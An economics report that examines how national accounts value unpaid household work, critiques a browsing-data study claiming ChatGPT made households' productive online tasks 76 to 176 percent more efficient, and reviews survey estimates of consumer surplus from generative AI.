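Here w is the lawyer's wage after tax and w_N is the wage of a household worker. Of the lawyer's $60, $20 is the value of the hour as production and $40 is the value she gets from cooking itself. If someone earns less than a housekeeper costs and still does the cleaning, the second part is negative, meaning the person dislikes the work.

Replacement cost is therefore the right price for household production, and opportunity cost is the right price in a broader measure of welfare that also includes leisure. For people who want paid work but cannot get it, replacement cost is right in both cases, because they have no wage to give up. Since productivity is about production, this result supports BEA's use of replacement cost. The basic model assumes that an hour of unpaid work equals an hour of hired work, so the result does not settle whether that is true.

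### Valuing the output directly

Instead of pricing hours, statisticians can count what households produce and apply a market price to each unit. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) does this for most services in its *Household Satellite Account, UK* (2025). It values transport by miles travelled and taxi prices, laundry by the number of washes and the price of a wash, and childcare at a childminder's hourly rate per child. It bases the value of meals on the food people eat at home. It then subtracts the cost of inputs such as fuel and ingredients.

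The argument for this method is that GDP treats market services the same way. Statisticians value a taxi ride at its fare, however long the driver takes. Likewise, if a British family finds a faster way to do its laundry, the recorded output stays the same.

A direct count needs a unit and a market price, though, and both are hard to find for some household work. The ONS still values cleaning, DIY and gardening by multiplying hours by a wage. Paperwork does not appear as a separate service, and its unit is unclear. Preparing a tax return has a market price, but comparing three insurance policies usually does not. The home version of a service may also differ from the one on sale, as a home-cooked dinner differs from a restaurant meal. Even where a unit exists, the data can be limited. The ONS found little change in the number of washes per household, so its laundry series mostly follows the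 number of households.

### How far the total depends on the method

BEA's estimate of household production for 2024 would add about 19 percent to GDP, while the ONS valued unpaid household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, or 61 percent of GDP. Britons do not do three times as much housework as Americans, and two differences in method explain at least part of the gap. The ONS values output at market prices, which are usually higher than the housekeeper's wage BEA uses for the same work. The ONS also counts more childcare, because it starts from the hours that children spend outside school, nursery and other formal care, whereas BEA counts childcare only when it is a person's main activity. Because coverage differs as well as valuation, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of valuing output, and neither percentage is very informative without its method.

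A change in the wage alone can also change the total a lot. Between 2019 and 2020, hours of unpaid work in the US account rose less than 3 percent, from 300 billion to 308 billion, while the wage of household workers rose from $10.93 to $12.71. The value of the hours rose by about $640 billion, less than $90 billion of which came from the extra hours. Bridgman and colleagues thought the higher wage was real, but acknowledged the pandemic had made the estimate less certain. At $20 an hour, the same 308 billion hours would have been worth $6.2 trillion instead of $3.9 trillion.

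The choice of wage can even reverse the trend in the estimated value of household production. Gautham and Folbre estimated this value for American households from 1965 to 2018, adjusting for household size and inflation. It fell by 25 percent, from $16,070 a year to $12,030, when they used a housekeeper's wage. It rose by about 46 percent when they used people's own wages, because those wages had grown much faster than housekeepers' pay. With either method, inequality grew more when they added the value of household production to income than when they counted market income alone.

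In *New Estimates of the Value of Unpaid Household Work for Canada, 2015-2019*, Sinclair and Besporstov calculated both replacement cost and opportunity cost, and compared generalist with specialist wages. They considered the gaps between the results informative, since these can show a society's differences in pay between men and women or between jobs.

### Two hours saved on housework

Suppose a household does ten hours of housework a week and statisticians value the time at $20 an hour, so the account records $200 of production. If AI cuts the work to eight hours, the account records $160. Recorded production falls by 20 percent, even though the household has the same clean kitchen and finished paperwork, plus two free hours.

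If statisticians valued the output instead, production would stay at $200 and output per hour would rise from $20 to $25, a productivity gain of 25 percent. Valuing each hour at an opportunity cost of $60 would not solve the problem, because the recorded value would still fall by 20 percent, from $600 to $480. Any method that multiplies hours by a fixed wage gives the same percentage drop.

The effect on extended GDP depends on how the household uses the two hours. The table below assumes that a paid hour adds $20 to GDP and that extra housework is as useful as the housework already done.

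| Use of the two saved hours | Change in extended GDP, housework valued by hours | Change in extended GDP, housework valued by output |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | −$40 | none |
| More housework | none | +$50 |
| Paid work | none | +$40 |

In the second row, ten hours of housework at the new speed produce what used to take twelve and a half hours, so the output is worth $250. In the third row, GDP rises by $40 in both columns, but measured household production falls by $40 in the column that values housework by hours. Valuing housework this way makes extended GDP $40 to $50 too low in every row. Even the output column leaves out the value of extra leisure, which requires other methods to measure.

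Online shopping may be a real example. Mandel (2021) calculated that the time Americans spent shopping for goods other than petrol and groceries fell by 27 percent per person between 2007 and 2018, while the amount they bought, adjusted for prices, rose by 25 percent. Purchases per hour of shopping therefore rose by about 70 percent (1.25/0.73). At a fixed wage, an account like BEA's would record this change as a 27 percent fall in the value of the time each person spent shopping. Mandel's figure probably overstates the gain, because paid warehouse staff and drivers took over picking and carrying that customers used to do.

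Housework provides an older parallel. Bridgman's *A Disaggregated View of Household Production Trends* (2023) found that the market's share of cleaning and laundry had shrunk slightly since 1965, so households had not made up for their falling housework hours by buying more of these services. Bridgman concluded that appliances had automated some of the work. In cooking, by contrast, the market's share of consumption rose from 12 percent in 1965 to 29 percent in 2019. A fall in hours can therefore mean either that people do a task faster or that they pay someone else to do it, and BEA's value for household production falls in both cases.

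AI's effect on recorded household production is likely to be modest at first. If AI halved the ten minutes a day that Americans spend on household management, narrowly defined, the recorded value would fall by roughly $100 billion at the hours and wage of 2020. That is less than a fifth of the increase that the higher wage caused in a single year.

### Why the price adjustment does not help

The drop from $200 to $160 is in current dollars, which reflect both quantities and prices. If AI had made housework 20 percent cheaper, a suitable price index would fall from 1.00 to 0.80, and dividing $160 by 0.80 would give $200 again. Statisticians adjust for falling computer prices in the same way.

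BEA has no price index for household production. Bridgman and colleagues used the price index for all services in GDP, reasoning that the price of household work should move with the price of its market substitutes. That index closely matched the indexes available for individual substitutes such as childcare. But it does not fall when people do their own paperwork faster. In the example it stays at 1.00, so household production adjusted for prices still drops to $160. Output per hour is $160 divided by 8 hours, or $20, as before.

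With this method, the labour part of real output per hour is the wage of household workers divided by the price index, W/P. It rises when housekeepers' pay grows faster than the price of services, whether or not anyone cleans faster. In 2020 their pay rose by 16 percent, so the account recorded a jump in the value of an hour of household work that was unrelated to how much people got done. The adjustment would measure productivity gains from AI correctly only if prices across the service sector fell in proportion to the time households save.

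The same difficulty affects the longest record of productivity at home. Bridgman (2013), in *Home Productivity*, an early version of a 2016 article, estimated output per hour of household work from 1929 to 2010. He included the services of housing in output and adjusted it with a price index for housing and domestic workers' pay. Productivity at home grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1948 to 1977, almost as fast as in the market economy, but then by only 0.02 percent a year to 2010, compared with 1.6 percent in the market. When he used a broader price index, home productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year after 1978. The slowdown appears with both indices, but its size depends heavily on the choice of index.

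Bridgman suggested that the appliances that had transformed housework were already widespread by the late 1970s, and that computers did less for homes than for offices because housework involves little information. The second point would not hold for household paperwork, and AI might succeed there even though earlier software did not. He also considered that the average skill of household workers, and with it their wages, may have fallen as skilled women moved into paid jobs. Estimates based on those wages cannot easily distinguish a real slowdown from low pay for domestic workers.

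Taylor and Heys (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, valued unpaid household work in Britain mostly by its output. They found instead that from 2005 until the pandemic, productivity in this work grew at least as fast as in the market sector. One reason was that people travelled further per hour. In 2022 household productivity was still 48.7 percent lower than market productivity, partly because making and mending clothes at home produces only about £2 of value an hour. These results are provisional. For most services, Taylor and Heys had pre-pandemic time-use data for only 2005 and 2015, and they assumed that productivity changed at a steady rate between those years.

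Schreyer and Diewert's model assumes that households become more efficient only by using more equipment or materials. They called this assumption rather restrictive, but made it because other efficiency gains are hard to estimate. They also described a correction for differences in skill. If a household member does μ times as much work in an hour as a hired worker, the right price for that hour is μ times the hired worker's wage. The same correction would work for AI. If someone using AI does ten hours' work in eight, μ is 1.25, and at a hired worker's wage of $20 an hour, the eight hours are worth 8 × 1.25 × $20 = $200. The American Time Use Survey does not record how much people get done, so researchers would have to time people doing the same household tasks with and without AI to apply the formula.

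### What the 2025 System of National Accounts asks for

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) still excludes most unpaid household services from GDP but covers them in a new chapter on well-being. A 2024 draft of that chapter, the United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, calls their exclusion a significant limitation of GDP as a measure of well-being. Under the draft, statisticians would record the time people spend on each service, its value in money and the cost of its inputs. Food for home cooking would count as an input to production, and a refrigerator would count as an investment.

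Countries do not have to publish accounts of unpaid work. ISWGNA (2024), the group of international organisations responsible for the SNA, explained that its recommendations cannot be enforced. It calls tables "standard" if all countries should produce them and "extended" if only some will manage to. These accounts are in the extended group, and Zwijnenburg and Payne write that countries will be encouraged to compile them.

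Their guidance also says that when someone does two things at once, the second activity counts as extra output only if a household would normally have to buy it as a separate service. Minding a toddler while cooking would qualify, since hiring out both jobs might take a cook and a babysitter. BEA still leaves such childcare out, partly because its data on this are inconsistent over time.

The United Nations draft recommends valuing unpaid work as national accountants already value non-market production such as government services, usually by adding up costs. That would leave the problem in the $200 example unsolved. But the draft also proposes a parallel account in hours, on the ground that money values alone are unlikely to capture everything unpaid work contributes. Readers could then see that a fall from $200 to $160 came from shorter hours and not from a lower wage, although they would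 still need some count of meals, washes or completed forms to know whether the household was producing less.

The draft's list of services groups bills and household administration with cleaning, repairs, pet care and gardening. A country that publishes only those broad categories will have no separate figure for the paperwork that AI is most likely to shorten.

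## ChatGPT in American homes, from browsing records of 2021 to 2024

Time diaries and household accounts contain little about how people use AI at home, partly because paperwork and planning take only a few minutes of an average day. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used more detailed browsing records to compare how American households spent their time online before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They estimated that taking up ChatGPT greatly increased the time households spent on leisure websites and did not change their time on productive websites, and inferred from this that ChatGPT had made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. The evidence of a shift towards leisure sites is reasonable. But the published percentages understate the gain that their model implies, and that gain is so large that the model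 or the estimates behind it must be wrong.

### The panel and the website labels

The records come from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences. In return for incentives such as free software, households install a program that logs every website they visit on their computer and how many seconds they spend there. Blank and colleagues started with 303,244 computers. They removed computers that were owned by employers, lacked data on income and age, or had hardly any browsing before ChatGPT's release, which left 199,783. Their main estimates compare 2022 with 2024 and cover 42,886 households, because many others had left the panel by 2024. They weighted the sample to match the income and age of American internet users.

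No standard list sorts websites by purpose, so the economists had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, label the 160,000 most visited ones. The model received each site's name and its owner's description, listed five main activities, then labelled the site as productive, leisure, or mixed. A separate label covers advertising networks and other sites that people do not visit on purpose. The productive label is broader than non-market work because it includes education, job search and paid work as well as shopping, health care and household tasks.

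| Label | Share of browsing time, 2021 | Largest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 55% | Google, Amazon, Bing |
| Mixed | 27% | YouTube, MSN, Yahoo |
| Leisure, without adult sites | 12% | Facebook, Instagram, Twitch |
| Adult sites and advertising networks | 6% | |

This scheme is weakest on search engines. Google alone accounts for a quarter of productive browsing time, and UCLA Anderson Review points out that a search counts as productive even if someone is looking for cat videos. YouTube takes up 14 percent of all browsing time, but none of that time counts as leisure.

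Two of the economists labelled the 70 most visited sites by hand and revised the model's instructions until its answers largely agreed with theirs, so agreement on those sites is not an independent test. They also tried matching each website's activities to those in the American Time Use Survey. This gave very similar labels, but many websites had no good match.

### Private use and the gaps by age and income

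By the end of 2024, people in 16.3 percent of the households had used ChatGPT at least once on the home computer. ChatGPT still accounted for only 0.40 percent of all browsing time, up from 0.14 percent a year earlier.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
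| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe these gaps as widening, which is true in percentage points. The gap between high and low incomes grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points, and the gap between young and old grew from 7.8 to 13.5. But the ratio between high and low incomes fell: high-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income households to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 1.5 times as likely in 2024. The ratio between young and old barely changed.

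Differences in what households do online, which make ChatGPT more useful to some than to others, explain little of the income and age gaps. In an earlier draft, *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) estimated how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to each household from the websites the household had visited before the chatbot's release. Differences in this measure, and in how strongly households responded to it, accounted for 2 to 8 percent of the income gap and 3 to 13 percent of the age gap.

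Browsing records from home computers capture only part of private use. In a survey from late 2024 that Blank and colleagues cite, 33.7 percent of respondents had used generative AI outside work, about twice the share among households in the panel. Among employed respondents, 26.4 percent had used it at work.

OpenAI's records also show that most use is unrelated to work. An OpenAI study of over 1.5 million chats put the non-work share at 73 percent, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. A 2026 OpenAI report put it at 69 percent of messages on consumer accounts. The lower figure probably reflects a different sample or method, because the non-work share was rising in OpenAI's series. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, and OpenAI's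 *2026Q1 update* (2026) described the split between work and other use in early 2026 as in line with past trends.

These figures overstate the private share of all ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only plans that individuals manage themselves and leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex. Messages unrelated to work are also a mixture of unpaid work, study and entertainment. In a Pew survey from February 2024, 17 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment and 17 percent had used it to learn something new.

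### Exposure as an instrumental variable

Between 2022 and 2024, households that took up ChatGPT increased their productive browsing by 71 percent and their leisure browsing by 48 percent, relative to households that did not. The share of their time on productive sites rose slightly. Treating these differences as the effect of ChatGPT would be misleading, because people may start using it when something else in their lives changes. Someone who loses a job, for example, may write cover letters with ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites, without the chatbot causing the extra browsing.

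Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes people more likely to take up ChatGPT but does not otherwise affect how their browsing changes. Their instrument is a household's AI exposure, which is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed qualify, but Facebook and Netflix do not. The average household spent about 11 percent of its browsing time on such sites.

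A job lost in 2024 could not have affected which websites a household used in 2021, so this measure avoids the problem with the simple comparison. The economists compared households of similar age and income in the same region, and adjusted for the broad types of website they used. For example, two households might both spend a lot of time on education sites, but only one might spend much of it on sites that ChatGPT can largely replace.

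Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing had grown by about 4 percent more than that of other households, and their total browsing by about 3 percent more. If exposure affects browsing only through ChatGPT, the extra users must account for the whole difference, even though they are only 2.5 households in every hundred. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a ratio:

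change in log leisure browsing ÷ change in the probability of using ChatGPT = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 1.512, or 151 log points. A log point is a hundredth of a unit of the natural logarithm, which is close to 1 percent for small changes. For a change as large as 151 log points, the approximation fails, and leisure browsing increased by a factor of e^1.512, or about 4.5.

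The division makes the result sensitive to small errors. If half of the 4 percent difference had some other cause, the estimated effect would fall from 4.5 times to about 2.1 times. The same would happen if exposure had led twice as many households to take up chatbots as the records show. The second error is plausible because the panel does not record phone use, so a household that uses ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-user even if its browsing at home changes.

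Some evidence suggests that the instrument is valid. Browsing trends did not differ significantly between more and less exposed households in the year before ChatGPT's release, and most of the divergence came in 2024, when more people started using the chatbot. But this does not rule out every other cause. For example, students who relied on homework sites in 2021 might have finished school by 2024 and had more time for games even without ChatGPT.

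### The estimated changes in browsing

The table gives the estimated effects of taking up ChatGPT. The 95 percent intervals follow from the published t-statistics.

| Browsing, 2024 compared with 2022 | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 times |
| Leisure sites | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 18.5 times |
| Productive sites | 1.0 times | about 0.4 to 2.8 times |
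| Mixed sites | 0.8 times | 0.2 to 2.6 times |
| Leisure share of browsing time | +31 points | +16 to +45 points |
| Productive share of browsing time | −21 points | −37 to −6 points |

The change in shares is much better established than the changes in hours. The best estimate is that time spent on productive browsing barely changed, but the data are also compatible with it falling by more than half or nearly tripling.

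The estimates for hours also fit together poorly. If leisure browsing grew by a factor of 4.5 from its average share in 2021, and productive and mixed browsing changed as in the table, total browsing would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.6. For total browsing to grow by a factor of 3.5, leisure would have had to make up about 70 percent of it in 2021. Some of the discrepancy may arise because households that took up ChatGPT due to their exposure differ from the average, and because effects on logarithms do not add up exactly. It is still a reason not to take the size of either estimate literally. Growth in total browsing by a factor of about 1.5 is within the interval and fits the 31-point increase in the leisure share.

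Blank and colleagues think that people finished productive tasks faster and spent the saved time on leisure. But productive browsing did not fall, so the records show no saved time. The additional hours on leisure sites must have come from something the panel does not cover, such as television, sleep, going out, or phone use. A person who starts watching Netflix on a laptop instead of a phone has no more leisure than before, but the panel records an increase.

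Phones matter more as people move their AI use to them. Comscore reports that AI assistants reached 23 percent of mobile users and 36 percent of desktop users in the first quarter of 2026. An article about the research (Stanford, 2026) describes ChatGPT users as spending their extra free time on Instagram, on Netflix or with friends, though browsing records cannot show time with friends. In the same article, Blank adds, less favourably, that people do not seem to be using the extra time to learn new skills.

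Official productivity figures would record hardly any of whatever people did with their time, and neither would a household account that values unpaid work by the hour, because productive hours did not change.

### What people browse around ChatGPT

More leisure browsing could also mean that ChatGPT makes leisure more enjoyable, for example by helping people with their games. Blank and colleagues could not read anyone's conversations, so they looked at which other sites people visited in the same half-hour as ChatGPT. They divided the records from 2022 to 2024 into about 3.6 million half-hour intervals. In 2024, about 1.1 percent of the intervals included a visit to ChatGPT.

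In those intervals, households spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites and 8 percent on leisure sites. Households that never used ChatGPT, matched by age, income, weekday and time of day, spent about 55 percent on productive sites and 21 percent on leisure sites. This supports the view that people mostly use ChatGPT at home for productive tasks.

However, Google accounts for 16 of the 25 points by which productive browsing was higher, and a Google search counts as productive whatever its purpose. Many of the other sites that were unusually common around ChatGPT use are for students, including the learning platform Instructure, the paraphrasing tool Quillbot, and Quizlet. Much of the home use in these records therefore appears to be homework rather than non-market work.

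The method also misses tasks that people complete entirely within ChatGPT. Someone who asks the chatbot a question instead of opening Wikipedia leaves no other trace of the task. Wikipedia visits were less common around ChatGPT use than in matched browsing by non-users.

Changes by type of website support the idea that ChatGPT replaces some searching. In the instrumental-variable estimates, the share of browsing time on search engines fell by 18 percentage points and the share on news sites by 4, while the share on games rose by 10. Search engines account for most of the fall in the productive share. Blank and colleagues also cite Padilla and colleagues, who found that people searched Google less for information after they adopted a chatbot, but did not search less when they only wanted to reach a particular website.

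### From browsing time to efficiency

Browsing records show how many hours people spent online but not how much they got done in that time. To infer efficiency, Blank and colleagues adapted a model from *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021), which used time diaries to study video games.

The model separates the two reasons people may spend more time on an activity, which are that they have more time overall or that the activity itself has improved. Activities that take a growing share of people's time when they have more of it are called time luxuries, and those that take a shrinking share are time necessities. In the American Time Use Survey, a young man with 1 percent more leisure spent about 2.5 percent more time on recreational computing, which makes it a strong luxury for this group.

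Men aged 21 to 30 increased their recreational computer time by 60 percent between 2004–07 and 2014–17. Their total leisure also grew, but Aguiar and colleagues would have expected that growth alone to produce a rise of 22 percent. They attributed the remaining 38 points to better games and computers. They used sleep and personal care for comparison, assuming that sleep technology had not changed much.

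Blank and colleagues instead treated leisure browsing as the stable activity and asked why productive browsing had not risen with it. They first estimated how both respond when people spend more time online, using rain because it keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by about 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent. In economic terms, leisure browsing is a luxury because it grows faster than total browsing, while productive browsing is a mild necessity because it grows slightly more slowly.

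The rest is arithmetic. If leisure browsing rose by 151 log points only because people had more time, productive browsing should have risen as well:

expected rise in productive browsing = (0.931 ÷ 1.374) × 151 ≈ 102 log points

The estimated rise was only 1 log point, and the economists attributed the gap of 101 log points to greater efficiency. The unrounded gap is 1.0135 in natural logarithms. Since e^1.0135 is about 2.76, they reported a gain of 176 percent.

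The lower figure of 76 percent applies if ChatGPT also improves leisure browsing, by half as much as it improves productive tasks, because better leisure would then explain part of the gap. This calculation also needs a value for η (eta), which measures how slowly an activity loses its appeal as people spend more time on it. The browsing data determine only how η compares between activities, so Blank and colleagues set its average to 0.9, the middle of the range in which productive tasks behave as a necessity and leisure as a luxury.

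They based the assumption about leisure on how many activities on each type of site ChatGPT could help with. They calculated that leisure sites were 0.23 times as exposed as productive sites, and took about double that ratio, 0.5, as a generous upper limit. The 0.23 appears to be wrong, because their own table gives an exposure of 17.7 percent for leisure sites and 50.7 percent for productive sites, a ratio of 0.35. Doubling 0.35 instead of 0.23 would lower the bottom of the range from 76 to about 71 percent.

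### What the 76 to 176 percent measures

The model's formula, for the case in which only productive tasks improve, is

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = gap

Here δ (delta) is the efficiency gain, so δ = 1 means people get twice as much done in an hour, and η is the value for productive tasks. The published percentages are a scaled version of this gain, exp((1 − η) ln(1 + δ)) − 1. Blank and colleagues label them as scaled in their table of results, but in their introduction they omit "scaled" and describe the result as roughly a doubling of efficiency.

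To find the gain itself, one has to divide the gap by 1 − η. With an average η of 0.9, the value for productive tasks is 0.931 × 0.9 = 0.838, so 1 − η is 0.162. With the unrounded gap of 1.0135, this gives

ln(1 + δ) = 1.0135 ÷ 0.162 ≈ 6.25, so 1 + δ ≈ 519

The formula in Aguiar and colleagues includes this division and gives the same answer. Taken literally, the top of the published range means households became about 519 times as efficient at productive online tasks. The table repeats the calculation for the other assumptions about leisure, keeping the average η at 0.9.

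| ChatGPT's effect on leisure, relative to productive tasks | Published scaled gain | Implied multiple of efficiency | Time for a task that used to take an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176% | 519 | 7 seconds |
| A quarter | 85% | 45 | 80 seconds |
| Half | 76% | 32 | 112 seconds |
| Equal | 66% | 23 | 155 seconds |

The multiples are so large because efficiency gains hardly change the time people spend on an activity when its η is close to 1. At these values, a true doubling of efficiency would lower productive browsing by only about 11 percent relative to what the model otherwise predicts, so only a very large gain could explain a gap of 101 log points.

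Choosing a different η does not help, because the implied multiple is at least 23 in all 16 combinations of assumptions that Blank and colleagues report, although the published percentages go down to about 1 percent. Their example of a very large saving is repairing a leaking tap, where ChatGPT replaces 20 to 30 minutes of browsing with an answer in under two minutes. That multiple, somewhat more than 10 to 15, is lower than every multiple in the table, even though the table's multiples are meant to be averages over all productive tasks, including ones where ChatGPT helps much less.

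The estimate for leisure browsing may be too high, the model may not describe how people divide their time online, or both. Either explanation is more likely than a 32-fold or 519-fold gain. If ChatGPT had no effect on leisure tasks and productive browsing stayed flat, a rise in leisure browsing of only 16 to 30 percent would imply a gain of 76 to 176 percent under the model. That increase is within the interval for the leisure estimate, and the bottom of the interval implies a gain of about 45 percent. The data therefore cannot distinguish a useful tool from an absurdly powerful one. Schubert, in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, acknowledges that the assumptions are open to debate but argues that they almost always imply very large gains.

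The comparison with workplace studies fails for the same reason. Blank and colleagues describe their range of 76 to 176 percent as larger than the workplace results but of a similar order of magnitude. They mention, for example, that novice customer-support agents became 34 percent more productive with an AI assistant, and that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent, which means 67 percent more output per hour. These workplace gains are unscaled, while the range for homes is scaled. Scaling the support agents' gain in the same way reduces it from 34 percent to about 5 percent. Without scaling, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.34 for the support agents and by a factor of 32 to 519 at home.

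They suggest that households might gain more than workers because people at home are often novices and because one question to a chatbot can replace visits to many websites. Both reasons are plausible and could well explain a gain twice as large as at work, but they cannot explain a gain in the hundreds of percent.

### How stable the estimates are

The estimates apply only to households that took up ChatGPT because of their earlier browsing. The instrument provides no information about ChatGPT's effect on other households, many of which would have tried it anyway or never used it. The households covered had the most to gain, so even a correct estimate for them would probably be too high for the average user.

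The estimates vary widely between groups. Leisure browsing in low-income households is estimated to have risen more than 90-fold, which suggests that the method does not measure hours reliably. The increases for middle- and high-income households are not statistically significant. Productive browsing rose about tenfold in older households, but this estimate is only weakly significant. The overall pattern of flat productive time and rising leisure is therefore an average over very different groups. By contrast, the leisure share rose in every age and income group, by 21 to 41 percentage points, though not always significantly.

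The November 2025 draft also gives different results for hours. In it, Blank and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT reduced productive activity, whereas in the March 2026 version they reported no change. The two versions differ more on total browsing time. For 2023 and 2024 together, the draft estimated that adopting ChatGPT lowered total browsing time by about 93 percent, while the March version estimated an increase of 3.5 times. The draft's estimate for 2024 alone is a smaller fall that is not statistically significant.

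The economists made several changes between the draft and the later version. They measured exposure over a different twelve months, labelled more sites, and compared two years instead of following households month by month. In the draft, they had also put almost no browsing time in the mixed category. The estimated increase in the leisure share changed little, from 27 points in the draft to 31 in the later version, but the efficiency calculation depends on hours.

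## Estimates of what free AI services are worth to consumers

Economists can estimate how much AI is worth to people by asking how much money they would want in return for giving it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used such answers to estimate that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is the most that users would pay for a service, minus what they do pay. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned only about $7 billion from generative AI in the US that year, according to Collis and Brynjolfsson's Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

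Later surveys estimated the annual consumer surplus at $172 billion in March 2026 and $183 billion in July. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so GDP leaves out nearly all of this value. But the totals depend heavily on a minority of users who say they would want hundreds of dollars to give up AI for a month.

### The choice experiment

The 2025 estimate is a simple product, as *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) shows:

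82 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion

The number of users came from a late 2024 survey in which 40 percent of adults regularly used generative AI. The $98 matches the mean from a July 2025 survey of 1,491 users in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated the survey in March 2026 with 1,908 users. Both samples came from the online panel Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded people who had never used generative AI.

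Each respondent answered a single question about money: would they give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a given sum? The survey picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. If someone accepts $50, a month of AI is worth at most $50 to them. One answer reveals little about one person, but the share of people who accept each sum traces out a demand curve. The economists fitted this curve to the answers:

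probability of accepting $p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median valuation, exp(−α/β), is the sum that half of users would accept to give up AI. The mean is the area, from zero to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each sum and keep AI.

The sum that people ask for to give up a product already accounts for what they pay for it. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that someone who gives up a product no longer has to buy it, so a subscriber can ask for less compensation. These sums therefore measure consumer surplus directly.

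| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Annual surplus, from the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Annual surplus, from the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The last row repeats the published calculation with the median instead of the mean, which gives less than a tenth of the official total in 2026. (The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) The mean is the right figure for a national total because heavy users' gains are real, but it is much harder to measure because it depends on the few people who turn down large sums.

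The $172 billion estimate also depends partly on the $500 cap. Twelve percent of respondents refused even the highest offer, and the calculation leaves out anything they would want above it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right to call the cap conservative. A curve with the published median and mean for 2026 would give a mean of about $65 with a cap of $200, and about $200 with a cap of $1,000.

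The growth rate is uncertain too. The economists combined valuations from July 2025 with an adoption rate of 48 percent from early that year, although the same series reached 55 percent by August. At 55 percent adoption, the surplus in July 2025 would have been about $133 billion, and the increase in the surplus to March 2026 would be 29 percent rather than 48 percent. Nguyen found that the average valuation fell slightly between March and July 2026, so all of the increase in the surplus over those months came from additional users.

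### GDP-B

The surveys are part of a larger project to supplement GDP. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of growth that includes the benefits of new and free goods. GDP misses these benefits, so it can fall even when consumers are better off. When people replace paid text messages with WhatsApp, for example, GDP reflects the lost sales but not the value of the free service.

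A manuscript of the article, *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), gives two formulas. The simpler one adds to GDP the income that users would need to be equally well off without the free good:

T = GDP + m × number of users

GDP-B growth factor = (T₁ ÷ T₀) ÷ P

Here m is the compensation per user, T₀ and T₁ are total income in the first and last year, and P is the rise in prices as a ratio. For Facebook, the economists found a median valuation of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million American users in 2017, this added $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so it added nothing to T₀. Including Facebook raised real growth from 2003 to 2017 from 28.82 percent to 29.50 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

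The other formula starts from the reservation price, the price at which nobody would use the product. Before a product exists, its price is in effect at least that high, so its arrival resembles a price cut. In simplified form:

addition to growth ≈ ½ × (reservation price − current valuation) × users ÷ initial GDP

The economists' preferred estimate of the reservation price for Facebook, about $2,800 a year in 2017 dollars, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth over the 14 years, or 0.11 points a year. But the reservation price is hard to estimate. Average annual growth ranged from 1.84 to 2.20 percent depending on the estimate used, compared with an official 1.83 percent.

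They used the median for Facebook so that extreme answers would not dominate. If they did the same for AI, it would add the $16 billion in the table, not the $172 billion. Comparisons between the two products therefore depend on which average the figures use. The median user in 2016–17 valued Facebook at almost four times what the median user in March 2026 said AI was worth.

### Valuing services by the time people spend on them

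Goolsbee and Klenow (2006), in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, inferred the internet's value from how long people spent online. Americans spent only about 0.2 percent of their budgets on internet access but about 10 percent of their leisure time online, so using the internet took mainly time rather than money. An hour online means more forgone earnings for someone with a higher wage. They compared time online among people with different wages to estimate how strongly use responds to the value of time, and put the consumer surplus at several thousand dollars a year per user.

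If demand is a straight line, the logic fits into one formula:

surplus = value of the time spent ÷ (2 × elasticity)

The elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the cost of time rises by 1 percent. Suppose someone spends ten hours a month online and values each hour at $20. With an elasticity of 1.5, the surplus is $200 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or about $67. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is $200, because someone who cuts their use less when the cost rises must value the service more.

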